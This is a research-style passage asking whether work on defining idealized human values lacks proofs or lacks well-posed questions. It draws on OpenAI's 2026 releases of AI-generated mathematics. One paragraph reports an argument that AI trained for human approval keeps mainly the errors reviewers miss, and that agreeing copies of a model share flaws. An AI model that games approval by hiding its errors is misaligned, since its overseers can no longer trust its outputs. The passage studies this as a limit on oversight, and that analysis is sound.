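AI systems began proving hard theorems in large numbers in 2026, which makes it possible to test whether the field lacked proofs. That August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing in total at its usual prices.

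In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. That is roughly one group for every eleven problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of computing with the company's ChatGPT Pro service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

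No theorem about idealized values seems to have come out of this work, and there is no sign that anyone asked for one. This means little by itself, because OpenAI had not released the model and the few people interested in idealized values may never have had a chance to use it. A shortage of people would explain the absence as well as a shortage of good questions would.

Researchers could have submitted few precise questions whose answers would matter, so a machine that solved one problem in eleven would have little to work on. Someone would have to fill the gaps in CEV, Ku's definition or QACI before anyone could pose a precise question about its output. "Does reflection lead people to better values?" is not yet a mathematical question. A repaired version of Kosoy's conjecture and some open questions about infra-Bayesian physicalism might be ready, but these are mostly about agents and utility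 functions in general.

Recent work on a related question supports this. Cross and colleagues introduced new definitions of optimization and catastrophe before proving their theorems about nearly correct values, and those definitions are much of their contribution. Their work also shows that people can still turn a vague worry about values into a mathematical question, at least when they take the right values as given.

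AI systems might write the definitions too, and they may already be useful for this. The difficulty is that people would have to judge the results. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an AI to win human approval leaves mainly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They also warn that copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. Suppose that a definition has an 80% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and that there is a 10% chance that a given AI model can recognize the flaw at all. If a thousand copies of the model search and find nothing, the probability of a flaw falls only to

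0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.78,

the same as after one copy's search.

If proofs were easy to produce, an informative experiment would still be possible. Someone could fill the gaps in Ku's definition with arbitrary choices, state a few desirable properties, and ask an AI to prove or refute each one. Refutations might come within days and lead to a better definition that failed in some new way, which would suggest that the field had mainly lacked feedback. If every repair led to the same failure, the shortage of ideas would look more serious. The field might also lack people to use the answers.
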